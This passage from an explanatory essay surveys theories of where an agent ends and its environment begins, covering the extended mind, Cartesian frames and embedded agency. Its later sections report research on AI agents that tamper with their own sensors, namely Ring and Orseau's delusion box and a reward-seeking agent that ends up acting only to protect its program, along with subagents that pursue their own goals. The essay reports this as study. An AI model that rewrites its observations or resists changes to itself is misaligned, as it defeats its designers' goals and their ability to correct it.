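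Andy Clark and David Chalmers described a similar case in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York and remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, wants to go too and looks up the address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, and part of his mind is outside his body. They don't extend this to everything a person consults. They include the notebook because Otto always has it with him, finds it easy to use, trusts it automatically, and accepted each entry when he wrote it down. Critics answer that an object can constantly affect someone's thinking without being part of it.

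Bohr's stick counts as part of the person or part of the environment depending on how the person uses it. Clark and Chalmers, by contrast, offer a criterion for what counts as part of the mind and claim that the notebook meets it. They think there is a correct boundary and that the usual one is wrong.

### Drawing the line at control

Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook on programs that learn from rewards, treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. A robot can't freely set its camera's reading, because the reading depends on the light. The camera therefore usually belongs to the environment, as do the robot's motors and an animal's eyes, muscles and skeleton. The reward is always outside the agent, even if the machine calculates it internally, because an agent that could set its own reward would have no task.

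This rule places the boundary at the limit of the agent's control, so its sensors usually fall outside the agent. Otto's notebook is outside Otto, and so is the hand that holds it. The agent may still know how things beyond the boundary work, just as someone may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it.

To apply the rule, however, one must already have some idea of which agent's control matters. The rule may also leave very little inside the agent if taken strictly, since people can't change their moods or beliefs at will. Sutton and Barto write that the boundary can be in different places for different purposes, and that a complicated robot may contain several agents, with one agent's decisions forming part of the situation that another faces.

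### Moving a step across the line

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) showed that the position of the boundary matters a good deal to the theory, even though the system behaves the same way wherever anyone draws it.

His main case is a program that learns to play video games. Programmers usually shrink the picture on the screen before feeding it to the program's neural network. They can count the shrinking as the environment's last step or the agent's first step without changing the code.

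The optimal value function depends on where the boundary is drawn. This function gives, for each state and action, the total reward to expect from taking that action and then playing as well as possible, usually with later rewards counting for less. Many programs learn by estimating it. A state is whatever crosses the boundary, so the function has a value for every full-size picture if the shrinking belongs to the agent, and for every small picture if it belongs to the environment. Two full-size pictures with different prospects may shrink to the same small picture, which then has a single value in place of two.

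Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations, A and B, and only one available action. The action earns a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The program can't tell A from B and estimates the reward as 0.5 in both. An analyst can draw the line before or after the step that merges A and B:

| | Line before the merging step | Line after the merging step |
|---|---|---|
| Situations | A and B | One |
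| True expected reward | 1 in A, 0 in B | 0.5 |
| Program's estimate | 0.5 in both | 0.5 |
| Average squared error | 0.25 | 0 |
| Guaranteed average reward | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row comes from a standard type of guarantee, which in this example is the best possible average reward minus twice the square root of the error. With the line drawn before the merging step, the guarantee is 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5, which is worthless because no reward is below zero. But the program earns 0.5 on average in both columns, because it has only one action to choose from.

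Jiang then developed an analysis whose guarantees don't depend on where the line is drawn. The usual analysis requires one of the program's candidate estimates to be correct in every state, whereas Jiang's requires it to be correct on average over the mixtures of situations that the program's possible policies would produce. (A further condition ensures that the program can find this estimate by minimising squared error.) The estimate of 0.5 meets this requirement whether the analyst counts one situation or two, so the guarantee is 0.5 either way. Jiang extended the method to an algorithm that learns over many steps. He doesn't recommend giving up the usual analysis, which is mathematically easier.

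Where the boundary is drawn can change which behaviour is optimal. Suppose a game ends in one of two situations, each with a different winning button, and an expert can see which situation has come up. The expert always wins by pressing the right button, so it has no reason to play the earlier part of the game well. A learner that can't tell the two situations apart has to rely on good earlier play, so copying the expert may teach it nothing useful. In the extreme case, the analyst includes all the outcomes of a computer's random number generator in the state. Nothing is then left to chance, and the "optimal" player knows every outcome in advance.

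Some quantities are the same wherever one draws the boundary. For example, a fixed policy, run many times from the usual starting conditions, has the same average total reward under every description. Jiang's work therefore suggests checking whether a claim about an agent still holds when the boundary moves. If it does, the claim is about the system, and if not, it is partly about the description.

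### A table of options against the weather

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) provides a way to describe many boundaries in the same world and compare them. A Cartesian frame over a set *W* of possible worlds has a set *A* of options for the agent, a set *E* of possible states of the environment, and a rule that assigns a world in *W* to each pair of option and state. One can draw a finite frame as a table. The agent's choice selects a row, the state of the environment selects a column, and the entry where they meet is the resulting world.

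Garrabrant (2020), in an earlier talk also called *Cartesian Frames*, used the example of a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Carry it | Umbrella, rain | Umbrella, sun |
| Leave it | No umbrella, rain | No umbrella, sun |
| Carry it only if it rains | Umbrella, rain | No umbrella, sun |
| Carry it only if it is sunny | No umbrella, rain | Umbrella, sun |

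Someone who has to decide without knowing the weather has only the top two rows, while someone who can look outside first has all four. The frame contains no sensor or observations, so sensing appears only as the two extra options.

Garrabrant replaces outputs and inputs with two kinds of property. A property is a set of worlds, such as all the worlds where the person has an umbrella.

- *S* is controllable if the agent can ensure it and can also prevent it. That is, at least one row lies entirely inside *S*, and at least one row lies entirely outside it.
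- *S* is observable if the agent can make any choice depend on it. That is, for any two options *a*₀ and *a*₁, there is an option that gives the same result as *a*₀ whenever the resulting world is in *S*, and the same result as *a*₁ whenever it isn't.

With two rows, the person can control whether they have the umbrella, but rain is not observable because no row amounts to "carry it if it rains, otherwise leave it". With four rows, rain is observable and the person can also control whether the umbrella matches the weather, so sensing has added to what they control.

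Garrabrant proved that no property is both controllable and observable, as long as the environment has at least one possible state. Suppose *S* is observable, and in some column (one possible state of the environment) option *a*₀ leads outside *S* while *a*₁ leads inside it. Since *S* is observable, some option must copy *a*₀ if the world is in *S* and *a*₁ if it isn't. If this option leads inside *S* in that column, it has to copy *a*₀, which leads outside. If it leads outside, it has to copy *a*₁, which leads inside. Both cases are contradictions, so every column must lie entirely inside *S* or entirely outside it. But if *S* were also controllable, one option would lead inside *S* in every column and another would lead outside it in every column, so no column could lie entirely on one side.

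In the example, an agent that could both observe and control whether it carries the umbrella would have the option "carry it if I'm not carrying it, and leave it if I am", which is impossible. People can still observe what they are holding, because an option here is a complete plan, and the theorem only rules out plans that depend on something the plan itself settles. Once the umbrella is in the person's hand, a table of their later choices can include that as a fact they observe.

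The definitions have some odd results. An agent with only one option observes everything, because the condition "copy *a*₀ or *a*₁" is trivially met when the two are the same. So a rock, described as having one option, would observe the weather perfectly. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* accepts this result, because "observable" in this theory means only that the agent can make its choices depend on something. Garrabrant also adds a third column in which a meteor strikes before the person is born. Every row now contains the meteor world, so the person can no longer control anything, though they can "observe" whether the meteor strikes. Assuming there will be no meteor removes the column and restores the person's control.

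The theory is useful here mainly because it gives exact rules for moving the boundary. Suppose Ann decides whether to take an umbrella and Ben decides whether they walk or drive. As a couple, they have four options against two kinds of weather. If Ben's decision moves into the environment, Ann has two options against four combinations of Ben's decision and the weather. The eight possible worlds are the same, but the couple can control whether they walk with an umbrella, while Ann can only prevent it, since Ben may decide to drive. If Ann hears Ben's decision before she makes hers, the choice between walking and driving is observable for her, although it is controllable for the couple. Garrabrant and colleagues call moving a decision into the environment externalizing, and the reverse internalizing.

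A similar operation changes how detailed the description is. In one of Garrabrant and colleagues' examples, someone can ask for chocolate or not, and the available snacks may be only oranges, only apples, oranges and chocolate, or apples and chocolate. If the description records only how much the person enjoys the snack, and they like both fruits equally, the four columns reduce to two. The frame no longer records which fruit is available, but it keeps everything that matters to the decision.

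Even the choice of basic options is not fixed. One can treat "carry" and "leave" as basic and build the conditional plans from them, or start with "match the rain" and "match the sun" and define "carry" as matching the rain when it rains and matching the sun when it is sunny. The first choice seems natural, but nothing in the table favours either. Garrabrant's approach also doesn't require deciding whether a speaker's output is the movement of the mouth or the words, because the speaker can control both.

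Cartesian frames can't be used to find an agent, though, because they assume that something can choose freely among the rows. Swapping the rows and columns produces an equally good frame with the weather as the agent. An interface has the same symmetry. The theory also leaves out what the agent wants and what it actually does.

### What a reference frame contains

Abel and colleagues go further than Garrabrant and argue that agency itself depends on a reference frame. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions and separate adapting from having a goal, which gives four requirements. They argue that judging whether a system meets each one first requires making a choice.

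The boundary is the simplest case, and their evidence for it includes Bohr's stick and Jiang's work. They also ask whether a system is the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings seems to be, while a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not. But whether Kenton and colleagues' causal test finds an agent can depend on which variables the modeller includes.

Goals are harder still, because almost any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always produces 20 degrees could have the goal of producing 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of appearing to be a rock. Researchers who infer a system's rewards from its behaviour face a precise version of this problem. A reward that is always zero is consistent with anything the system does, because it makes every behaviour optimal. These researchers need a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations,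 to decide which goals are meaningful.

One observer may count any change in a system's output as adaptation, while another may require a change in the rule that produces the output. A working thermostat adapts by the first standard, because its switch responds to the temperature, but not by the second, because its thresholds stay the same. Abel and colleagues quote Lotfi Zadeh, who argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something.

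"Agency Is Frame-Dependent" (Abel et al., 2025) concludes that any measurement of a system's agency must be relative to a boundary, a set of causal variables, a principle for recognising goals and a standard for adaptation. The argument is philosophical, and the paper leaves a mathematical definition and a proof for later work.

### From several choices to an arbitrary one

Abel and colleagues also call these choices arbitrary. This could mean only that the facts don't force everyone to make the same choice, which their examples support well. It could also mean that no choice is better than any other, which their examples don't show. They write of "plausible" boundaries and ask which principles for selecting a frame are defensible, and there would be no reason to ask this if every choice were equally good.

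A reward of zero fits a thermostat that warms a cold room, but it would fit just as well if the thermostat cooled the room further. It therefore doesn't help predict what the thermostat will do. The goal "keep the room near 20 degrees" is a better hypothesis because cooling a cold room would count against it, though warming the room doesn't prove it.

Two of their supporting claims are also quite limited. They claim that the choice of variables changes the verdict about the source of an action in some cases, and that many systems are adaptive under one frame but not another. These claims leave room for systems that count as agents under every reasonable frame, or under none. Measuring a height requires a unit, but a church is taller than a dog in every unit. Similarly, we may have to specify a frame before judging whether a bird or a rock is an agent, even if all sensible frames give the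 same answer. The thermostat is a borderline case because sensible frames disagree about it.

In physics, where the term "reference frame" comes from, a measurement can depend on the frame and still be reliable. A train's speed depends on whether one measures it from the platform or from another train, but physicists have exact rules for converting one measurement into the other, and observers in both frames agree about whether the trains collide. A theory of agency would need similar conversion rules, and facts that hold in every frame. Garrabrant's operations provide conversion rules for the boundary, and Jiang identified some quantities that stay the same under conversion. Nobody cited by Abel and colleagues has done this for all four choices together.

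A boundary can also depend on what an agent can do without being a matter of taste. Chiribella (2018), in *Agents, subsystems, and the conservation of information*, starts from the idea that the physical world isn't already divided into subsystems. He defines an agent solely by the operations it can perform on a larger system. Two agents act independently if the order of their operations makes no difference, as when one person can switch only the left lamp and another only the right. An agent's subsystem is, roughly, the part of the larger system that no independent agent can affect.

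This boundary depends on what the agent can do, so it may differ between agents. But which operations an agent can perform is a physical fact, and those operations mathematically determine the subsystem. In one of Chiribella's quantum examples, several different sets of operations produce the same subsystem. His definition covers only one aspect of agency, as he notes, and it requires a list of operations. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that a boundary is arbitrary just because it is relative to an agent.

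### Patterns that earn their place

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed one way to choose among descriptions. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguished three ways to predict what a system will do: calculate from its physics, rely on what it was designed to do, or assume that it has beliefs and goals and will act sensibly on them. He called the last the intentional stance. It works well for a chess program, because a player can often predict a strong move without knowing anything about the circuits, but it adds nothing to physics in predicting how a rock will roll down a hill.

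For Dennett, a system has beliefs and goals if we can reliably predict its behaviour by attributing them to it. We can apply the same test to boundaries. Treating a cat as one agent lets us predict that it will go to its food, but we can't predict much about an object made up of half the cat and some of the carpet without first working out what the cat will do.

One objection is that usefulness depends on who is predicting. A being that could calculate the path of every atom wouldn't need to treat anything as an agent. Dennett imagined Martians who could do this for a stock market, and argued that they would still miss something real. A trader could place the same order, with the same effect on the market, through countless different movements of the fingers or voice, and the Martians would see each movement without seeing what those movements had in common.

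In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argued that a pattern exists in data if there is a more efficient way to describe the data than listing every piece, whether or not anyone notices it. But he also allowed that two people could find different patterns in the same data, one simpler and the other more accurate, and neither would be mistaken. His test therefore rules out many boundaries but can still leave more than one. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as a possible principle for selecting frames, so Dennett's view could complete their account as easily as oppose it.

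### A line in the coarse description

John Wentworth, who defended the use of calculated variables in Markov blankets, has argued that an agent's boundary exists only in a coarse description. A fully detailed description contains only atoms affecting other atoms, with no clear channels for input and output. Most of that detail is lost at a distance. For example, the motions of the hot gas inside one star hardly affect a distant star, which responds to little more than the first star's mass, position and momentum.

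Wentworth applies the same idea to a program running on a laptop. If the program multiplies 5 by 12 and adds 3, the user sees 63 on the screen. The voltages in the individual transistors make no difference to the user unless somebody opens the case and measures them. In the same way, only a summary of what happens inside an agent reaches distant parts of the world, and only a summary of the world reaches the agent. Wentworth calls these summaries the agent's actions and observations. The coarse description leaves out the noisy region between the agent and those distant parts of the world.

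On this account, the question of whether a person begins at the eye, the light-sensitive cells or the optic nerve has no exact answer, and we rarely need one. All three carry much the same information about distant objects, so they lead to nearly the same coarse description. For action, the agent includes whatever it treats as under its control when it plans, which for a driver may include the car. An agent can also be wrong about its own observations, because an observation here is a summary of the environment, and the signal that reaches the agent through the noisy region may distort it.

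The exact position of the boundary is unimportant only where the parts on either side of it carry the same relevant information. Moving it past the optic nerve makes little difference because the nerve preserves most of what matters. In Jiang's example, however, moving it past the step that merged A and B made a large difference because that step discarded the fact that determined the reward.

Wentworth's proposal also depends on what counts as far away. If an instrument across the room were sensitive enough to pick up details of the laptop's circuits, the summary that screens off the laptop from the room would have to include those details. This dependence seems acceptable, because which details reach a given instrument is again a physical fact.

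### Where the explanation stops

Rovelli (2020), in *Agency in Physics*, gives the description a larger role by defining the agent as the system whose physical links are neglected in a given account. For example, a physicist may explain that a gas gets hotter when something compresses it. A person might compress it by pushing a piston, or the wind might by driving air down a mountainside. The gas behaves the same way in both cases, and both the person and the wind are agents in this account because it doesn't explain why the person pushed or the wind blew.

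This sense of "agent" is very broad, and Rovelli separates several narrower ones. A meteorite that hits the Moon is an external agent if we don't ask where it came from. A computer that controls a door is an internal agent, because we could work out why it opened it. A person deciding whether to open a door is an independent agent, because what goes on inside them is too complex for us to reconstruct.

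Rovelli's account of choice involves ignoring causes, but it also includes a physical condition. In his model, a warm body occasionally passes a little heat to one of *N* cooler bodies. Before the contact, all *N* have the same average energy. Afterwards, one has more, and no one could have predicted which one from the large-scale facts. Selecting one of *N* alternatives produces log₂ *N* bits of information, or 3 bits if there are eight bodies. The heat flow also increases entropy, and Rovelli argues that this increase has to be larger than the information produced. No such choice could occur if everything were at the same temperature.

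So even in Rovelli's account, the describer chooses only which large-scale variables to follow. Whether those variables are enough to predict what happens next is a fact about the world, and so is the difference in temperature. His model explains how a system can have an effect that the large-scale description didn't determine in advance. But the model includes no goal or sensor, and a warm body counts as an agent in it, so it explains why we treat some events as the start of a causal story better than it explains how a cat differs from the wind.

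### Whether a theory owes a single boundary

The dispute over whether Markov blankets can locate an agent without extra premises raised the same issue. One published reply to Bruineberg and colleagues is that nobody should expect a general theory of agents to identify a single boundary. According to the reply, relying on further assumptions is not arbitrary, and it is not a reason to think that agents are only useful fictions.

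The reply is reasonable, because general theories usually need particular facts before they apply to a case. The theory of gravity doesn't specify where the Earth's atmosphere ends, and engineers and astronomers can use different limits without doubting that there is an atmosphere. But the reply doesn't help Hohwy, or anyone who claims that Otto's notebook simply is or isn't part of Otto.

For many purposes, it matters little where the boundary is drawn. If a heater burns out, an engineer who counts it as part of the thermostat will say the agent has broken, and one who doesn't will say the agent is intact but its environment has changed. They can translate each other's reports exactly, and both will replace the same part.

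## What goes wrong when a theory places the agent outside its environment?

An engineer who decides whether a heater belongs to the thermostat or to the room is outside both, but an agent that plans its own actions is part of the world it is planning for. If it reasons with a Cartesian boundary between itself and that world, it leaves itself out of its own model of the world. Demski and Garrabrant group the resulting difficulties into four problems that overlap a good deal. They present these mainly as puzzles about how agency works, and don't claim that any one of them will make a particular machine fail.

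### Choosing when the choice is part of the world

Suppose an agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, would choose by running each of its candidate environments on both actions and comparing the rewards. An embedded agent that knows its own program may be able to work out which bill it will take, which makes the other bill hard to evaluate. If it is certain to take the ten, the probability that it takes the five is zero, and the formula for the expected result of taking the five divides zero by zero.

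Using proofs in place of probabilities leads to a stranger failure. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is larger than *y*, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. Given enough time to search, this agent always takes the five:

1. Let *P* be the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". Suppose a proof of *P* exists.
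2. The agent finds the proof, compares 5 with 0, and takes the five.
3. *P* is then true. The agent gets 5 for taking the five, and since it doesn't take the ten, logic counts any statement that begins "if I take the ten" as true.
4. The agent's logic can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that a proof of *P* would make *P* true.
5. By a result called Löb's theorem, a logic that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. So a proof of *P* does exist, and the agent finds it.

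More thought doesn't correct the mistake, because the agent's reasoning contains no error of logic.

Some uncertainty about its own behaviour may not help the agent either. Suppose it nearly always takes the left-hand path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. When it considers going right, it also expects the other effects of the damage, so the right-hand path looks bad wherever it leads. The agent could occasionally try each action at random to learn the results, but a random act can have different results from the same act done routinely. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an interviewer hiring a security guard can read an applicant's source code. The interviewer would reject an applicant with a settled policy of stealing, but might not predict a single random theft, which could then go unpunished.

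People have no difficulty taking the ten, apparently because they set themselves apart from the world and think only about external consequences. So a Cartesian boundary is useful for making decisions, but nobody has fully explained how an agent can use one while knowing that it is part of the world. The position of the boundary also matters when an agent has copies. Two robots that run the same program and have had the same experiences will presumably make the same choice. Whether each robot should think of itself as controlling one body or both depends on where it draws the boundary.

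### A world too large to model

AIXI learns by eliminating candidates from a list of complete environments. An embedded agent can't learn this way because it is too small to store even one of them. A complete description of its environment would have to include the agent, and a complete model of the agent would be as large as the agent.

Limiting the candidates to small programs creates a new problem. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes a predictor that considers only programs up to a certain length that run for at most *t* steps between observations. The predictor needs more than *t* steps to run them all. Any world that contains the predictor must also run for more than *t* steps, so it can't be one of the candidates. The predictor therefore assigns zero probability to its own existence.

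A learner may never settle on an answer if the truth is not among its hypotheses. Suppose it considers only two hypotheses about a coin, and starts with even odds between them: that the coin lands heads three times in four, or that it lands heads one time in four. The coin is actually fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. The odds are therefore 81 to 1 for the first hypothesis whenever heads lead by four, and 81 to 1 against it whenever tails lead by four. Both leads keep recurring with a fair coin, so the learner swings between near-certainties for ever. Demski and Garrabrant list such oscillation among the possible problems, along with badly calibrated probabilities and wrong conclusions about causes.

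An agent could also know the true laws of physics and still be unable to work out most of what follows from them. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this, since it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. One early attempt at a replacement, logical induction, requires only that nobody can exploit the reasoner's beliefs with bets that are quick to compute.

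### Trusting a successor

An embedded agent can change itself or build something more capable to continue its work. Demski and Garrabrant treat both as versions of one problem, because for an embedded agent its future self is another part of the world. The agent can't check all of its successor's decisions in advance, since the point of having a better successor is that it will make better ones. People face a mild version of this when they plan a driving route through a new city and decide the details on the way.

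Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes, and trusts its future self to do whatever needs doing. On Monday it has no reason to press it, because it can leave the job to Tuesday's self. Each later self reasons the same way, so the agent never presses the button. An agent that trusts its successors without a reason is prone to this kind of delay.

Trusting a successor because its reasoning is sound doesn't solve the problem if the successor uses the same logic as the agent. The agent would have to accept that anything this logic can prove is true. By Löb's theorem, a logic that can prove this about itself for every statement can prove every statement, including false ones. Researchers have found ways to avoid both failures only for limited kinds of agent, such as one that is satisfied with any result above some threshold.

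### Parts that work against the whole

An agent made of parts may have to give some of them goals. For example, an agent that builds houses might assign the stairs to a subsystem whose only goal is to build stairs, and the subsystem could use up timber needed for the walls. The designers can try to prevent this if they created the subsystem on purpose, but it is harder to prevent when a search through many possible programs happens to select one that pursues a goal.

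Demski and Garrabrant use evolution as a real example. Natural selection favours organisms that reproduce, but it has produced organisms with many other desires, which usually lead to reproduction. Some of those organisms now understand evolution and even manipulate it.

Testing a part before relying on it gives only limited assurance. Suppose a program must print nothing but 1s, and a tester who can't read its code watches the output. Some programs print 1s for a long time and then print a 0. The longest delay among programs of a given length grows with that length faster than any computable function, so no formula a tester could calculate gives a long enough waiting time for every length.

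### An agent that rewrites its own observations

An embedded agent can usually reach its own sensors. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, model this with a "delusion box" that sits between the agent and the world. At each step, the agent sends an action to the world and a program to the box. The box runs the program on the observation the world returns and gives the agent the result. At the start, the box passes observations through unchanged.

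They then ask which of four AIXI-like agents would use the box:

| Agent | What it maximises | Uses the box? | What reaches it from the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward number in its observations | Yes | Everything except the true reward |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet its goal, the sooner the better | Yes | Little or nothing while it uses the box |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes | Little or nothing while it uses the box |
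| Knowledge-seeking | The number of possible environments it can rule out, weighted by probability | Not consistently | Everything it doesn't block |

The reward-seeking agent programs the box to report the highest reward, 1, at every step. It doesn't have to be sure that the box exists. Ring and Orseau calculate that an agent expecting an average reward of *r* without the box will use it once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − *r*). With an average reward of 0.5, that threshold is two thirds.

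For the goal-seeking agent, success is worth half as much with each step of delay. If it needs ten steps to reach the goal in the world and three to fake the right observations with the box, a 1 in 128 chance that the faking works is enough to make both options equally valuable. The prediction-seeking agent sets the box to produce monotonous observations, which it can predict perfectly. The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the box, because it can't learn about the rest of the world from observations it has written itself.

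Ring and Orseau next allow the world to read and rewrite the agent's program. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box can now get the maximum reward for as long as its program stays intact, so all it has left to do is protect that program. They argue that, in a simple case, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. The prediction-seeking agent is worse off, because it has to look at the world to spot threats, and looking causes prediction errors.

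The paper presents most of this as arguments, not theorems, and its survival result covers only an agent that already knows its environment and can turn into just one other program. The basic point about reward is still hard to dispute, because the delusion box lets the agent control its own reward, which Sutton and Barto's boundary rules out.

A partial remedy is to change what the agent evaluates. Soares imagines an agent that gets reward when its video input shows smiling faces, and that puts a photograph of smiling faces in front of its camera. An agent that predicts its future reward will rate this plan highly. Demski and Garrabrant describe a proposal by Daniel Dewey in which the agent predicts what will happen and applies its current utility function (its rule for scoring outcomes) to the prediction. If that function scores how people are doing, the photograph doesn't raise the score,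 and the agent has no reason to put it there.

This only works if the agent's model of the world is reasonably accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts this requirement but points out that an agent with a bad model can fail in simpler ways, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. Even with an accurate model, someone still has to specify the utility function, and the agent must be able to find people in its model.

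### Linking a world model to the senses

AIXI scores a candidate program only by its output, so it doesn't need to identify which part of the program represents a chair or a person. An agent whose goal concerns things in the world, however, has to find the parts that represent them. Soares gives the example of making as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms each bonded to four others. Even if a program correctly predicts a camera's pictures, nothing indicates which patterns in its memory represent carbon atoms. If the program models the world using quantum mechanics and the designers defined the goal in terms of simple atoms, there may be no exact match.

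The reverse problem is getting from a physical description to the agent's own data. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (Bensinger, 2013) points out that a theory of physics describes atoms or fields, while an agent's data might be a string of colours. A bridge hypothesis is a belief about how the two correspond.

His example is an imaginary program called Cai, which receives four patches of colour at a time, each cyan, yellow or magenta. Cai supposes that it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid and that the patches show the tiles to its south, west, north and east, which may be black, white or grey. Two hypotheses fit everything it has seen so far:

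- Black always looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta. The laws by which tiles change have several exceptions.
- The colours match in the same way, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan. The only law is that neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades.

So one hypothesis combines a simple bridge with complicated physics, and the other does the reverse. They predict different colours from now on, so the choice between them matters. If bridges can be arbitrarily complicated, even a universe made up of a single apricot could explain all of an agent's experience, with a separate rule for each atom. If bridges have to be very simple, the agent will conclude that the world is made of things shaped like its own sensations.

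Suppose, with invented figures, that the first hypothesis needs 30 bits to describe its physics and 5 to describe its bridge, while the second needs 20 and 12. The second is 3 bits shorter in total, so AIXI's weighting rule gives it 8 times the weight of the first. If the designers decide that each bit of bridge should count double, the totals become 40 and 44, and the first hypothesis gets 16 times the weight of the second. *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* gives this as one reason bridge hypotheses are awkward. Another is that a bridge that works for one brain may fail after someone adds new hardware to that brain.

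An agent that only has to predict colours needs no separate bridge, because a program that outputs the right colours already contains whatever translation it needs. But an agent that may replace its own camera or circuits needs to know which physical changes will alter its data and which will alter its thinking, and a forecast of colours doesn't separate them. Bensinger argues against having designers build in a fixed bridge, because they aren't certain how the machine's states arise from physics and could still be wrong even if they made the machine certain. His sequel, *Bridge Collapse* (2014), discusses the consequences for the prediction method inside AIXI.

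Soares adds that a question comes before any bridge, namely which possible worlds contain the agent. We need to answer it to judge how well an agent learns about a world that contains it, and he reports that researchers have found it difficult to define what it means for a world to "embed" a program.

### An AIXI that predicts its own actions

AIXI's hypotheses take its actions as given and predict only its percepts, which are observations and rewards. The most direct way to put AIXI into its world is to have each hypothesis generate the whole history, so that it predicts actions as well as percepts. Theorists had generally assumed that this would fail. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call the modified agent joint AIXI and set out to prove that it fails.

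Joint AIXI gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted its past actions well, which can make its predictions of percepts worse. Suppose two hypotheses start out equally likely. The first is that actions are fair coin tosses and each percept repeats the action. The second is that the action is 1 with 99 percent probability and the percept is always 1. For ten rounds, every action and every percept is 1, and both hypotheses predict the percepts perfectly. Then the action is 0. AIXI, which ignores how likely the actions were, still gives each hypothesis a weight of one half. Joint AIXI gives the second hypothesis about 95 percent, because that hypothesis predicted the first ten actions much better. It therefore predicts a percept of 1, although the percept will be 0 if the first hypothesis is true.

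This mistake is temporary, since the 0 rules out the second hypothesis. Wyeth and Hutter adapt an earlier theorem to show that prediction errors can also last. In their example, the environment only repeats each action, 0 or 1, as the next percept. They prove that for at least one infinite sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives to the correct percept falls short of 1 by more than some fixed amount infinitely often. The product of the probabilities it gave to all the percepts so far shrinks towards zero.

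AIXI's ordinary predictor can't do this badly, because one of its hypotheses is "repeat the action". That hypothesis is always right, so the product never falls below its starting weight.

The result depends on the fact that the predictor's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs it considers stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter also study a normalised version, which rescales these probabilities so that they add up to 1. They prove that it eventually learns any deterministic environment, whatever the actions are, as long as the history never ends. Together, the two results imply that in the example of the repeating environment, the probability missing from the correct percept goes mostly to the history ending and very little goes to the wrong percept. For instance, the predictor might give 60 percent to the correct percept, 0.1 percent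 to the wrong one and the rest to there being no further percept. Rescaling would then give the correct percept 99.8 percent.

The failure also assumes that an adversary chooses the actions, and no computer program could produce the sequence that defeats the predictor. Wyeth and Hutter allow for this worst case because joint AIXI chooses its actions by a calculation that none of its own hypotheses can reproduce, which makes it hard to guarantee anything about those actions. But joint AIXI would choose for itself and might never choose such a sequence. The theorem therefore doesn't show that joint AIXI would behave badly, and nobody knows whether it would. It is also an open problem whether the normalised version can learn environments that involve chance, though Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely that it can.

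### Repairs and their costs

AIXI is more powerful than any environment it considers, so it can't consider a world that contains a second AIXI. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, remove this limitation with reflective oracles. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle also answers questions about machines that consult it, and it avoids paradox by sometimes answering at random. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether its own output is more likely to be 1 than 0, then outputs the opposite of what the answer predicts. Either fixed answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the machine outputs 1 exactly half the time, and neither answer is wrong.

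With such an oracle, AIXI's hypotheses can include worlds that contain agents as powerful as itself. Its own actions come from the same class of processes as its hypotheses, so there is no longer a reason to treat those actions as an adversary's. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, partly because a program can approximate a suitable oracle increasingly well over time. The drawback is that the agent still has unlimited computing power and knows every consequence of its beliefs. It therefore doesn't face the problem of a world too large to think through, and it is unclear how it would regard a chance to improve itself.

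Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It predicts its own later actions and searches one step ahead for the best action. Its guarantees require that the policies it considers include an optimal one, which Wyeth and Hutter note is easy to arrange with reflective oracles. Self-AIXI treats agent and environment as independent at the start, so it keeps part of the boundary that joint AIXI removes.

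Orseau and Ring went much further in 2012 with space-time embedded intelligence. In their most extreme model, the agent is just a set of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world. The world can rewrite those bits like any others, so a falling anvil needs no special treatment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) calls the framework elegant, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Soares objects that someone has to supply the probabilities of different worlds, which a theory of learning should provide. Demski and Garrabrant object that the theory judges an agent from the viewpoint of a superintelligent designer who chooses its bits from outside the universe, so on this reading the designer replaces the machine as the Cartesian agent.

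Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021) addresses Soares's question about which worlds contain a given program. Its hypotheses describe the physical world and the outputs of computer programs together, and a mathematical test determines which programs a world is running. The agent locates itself by finding its own program among them, so the theory doesn't need to assume a special channel for observations. "Infra-Bayesian" means that the agent uses sets of probability distributions. It prepares for the worst distribution in the set, so none of them has to describe the world in full. Kosoy's original version places an odd restriction on the agent's goals. The agent can value a computation's running but can't prefer that a computation not run, so it couldn't count a simulated life of misery as worse than no life at all.

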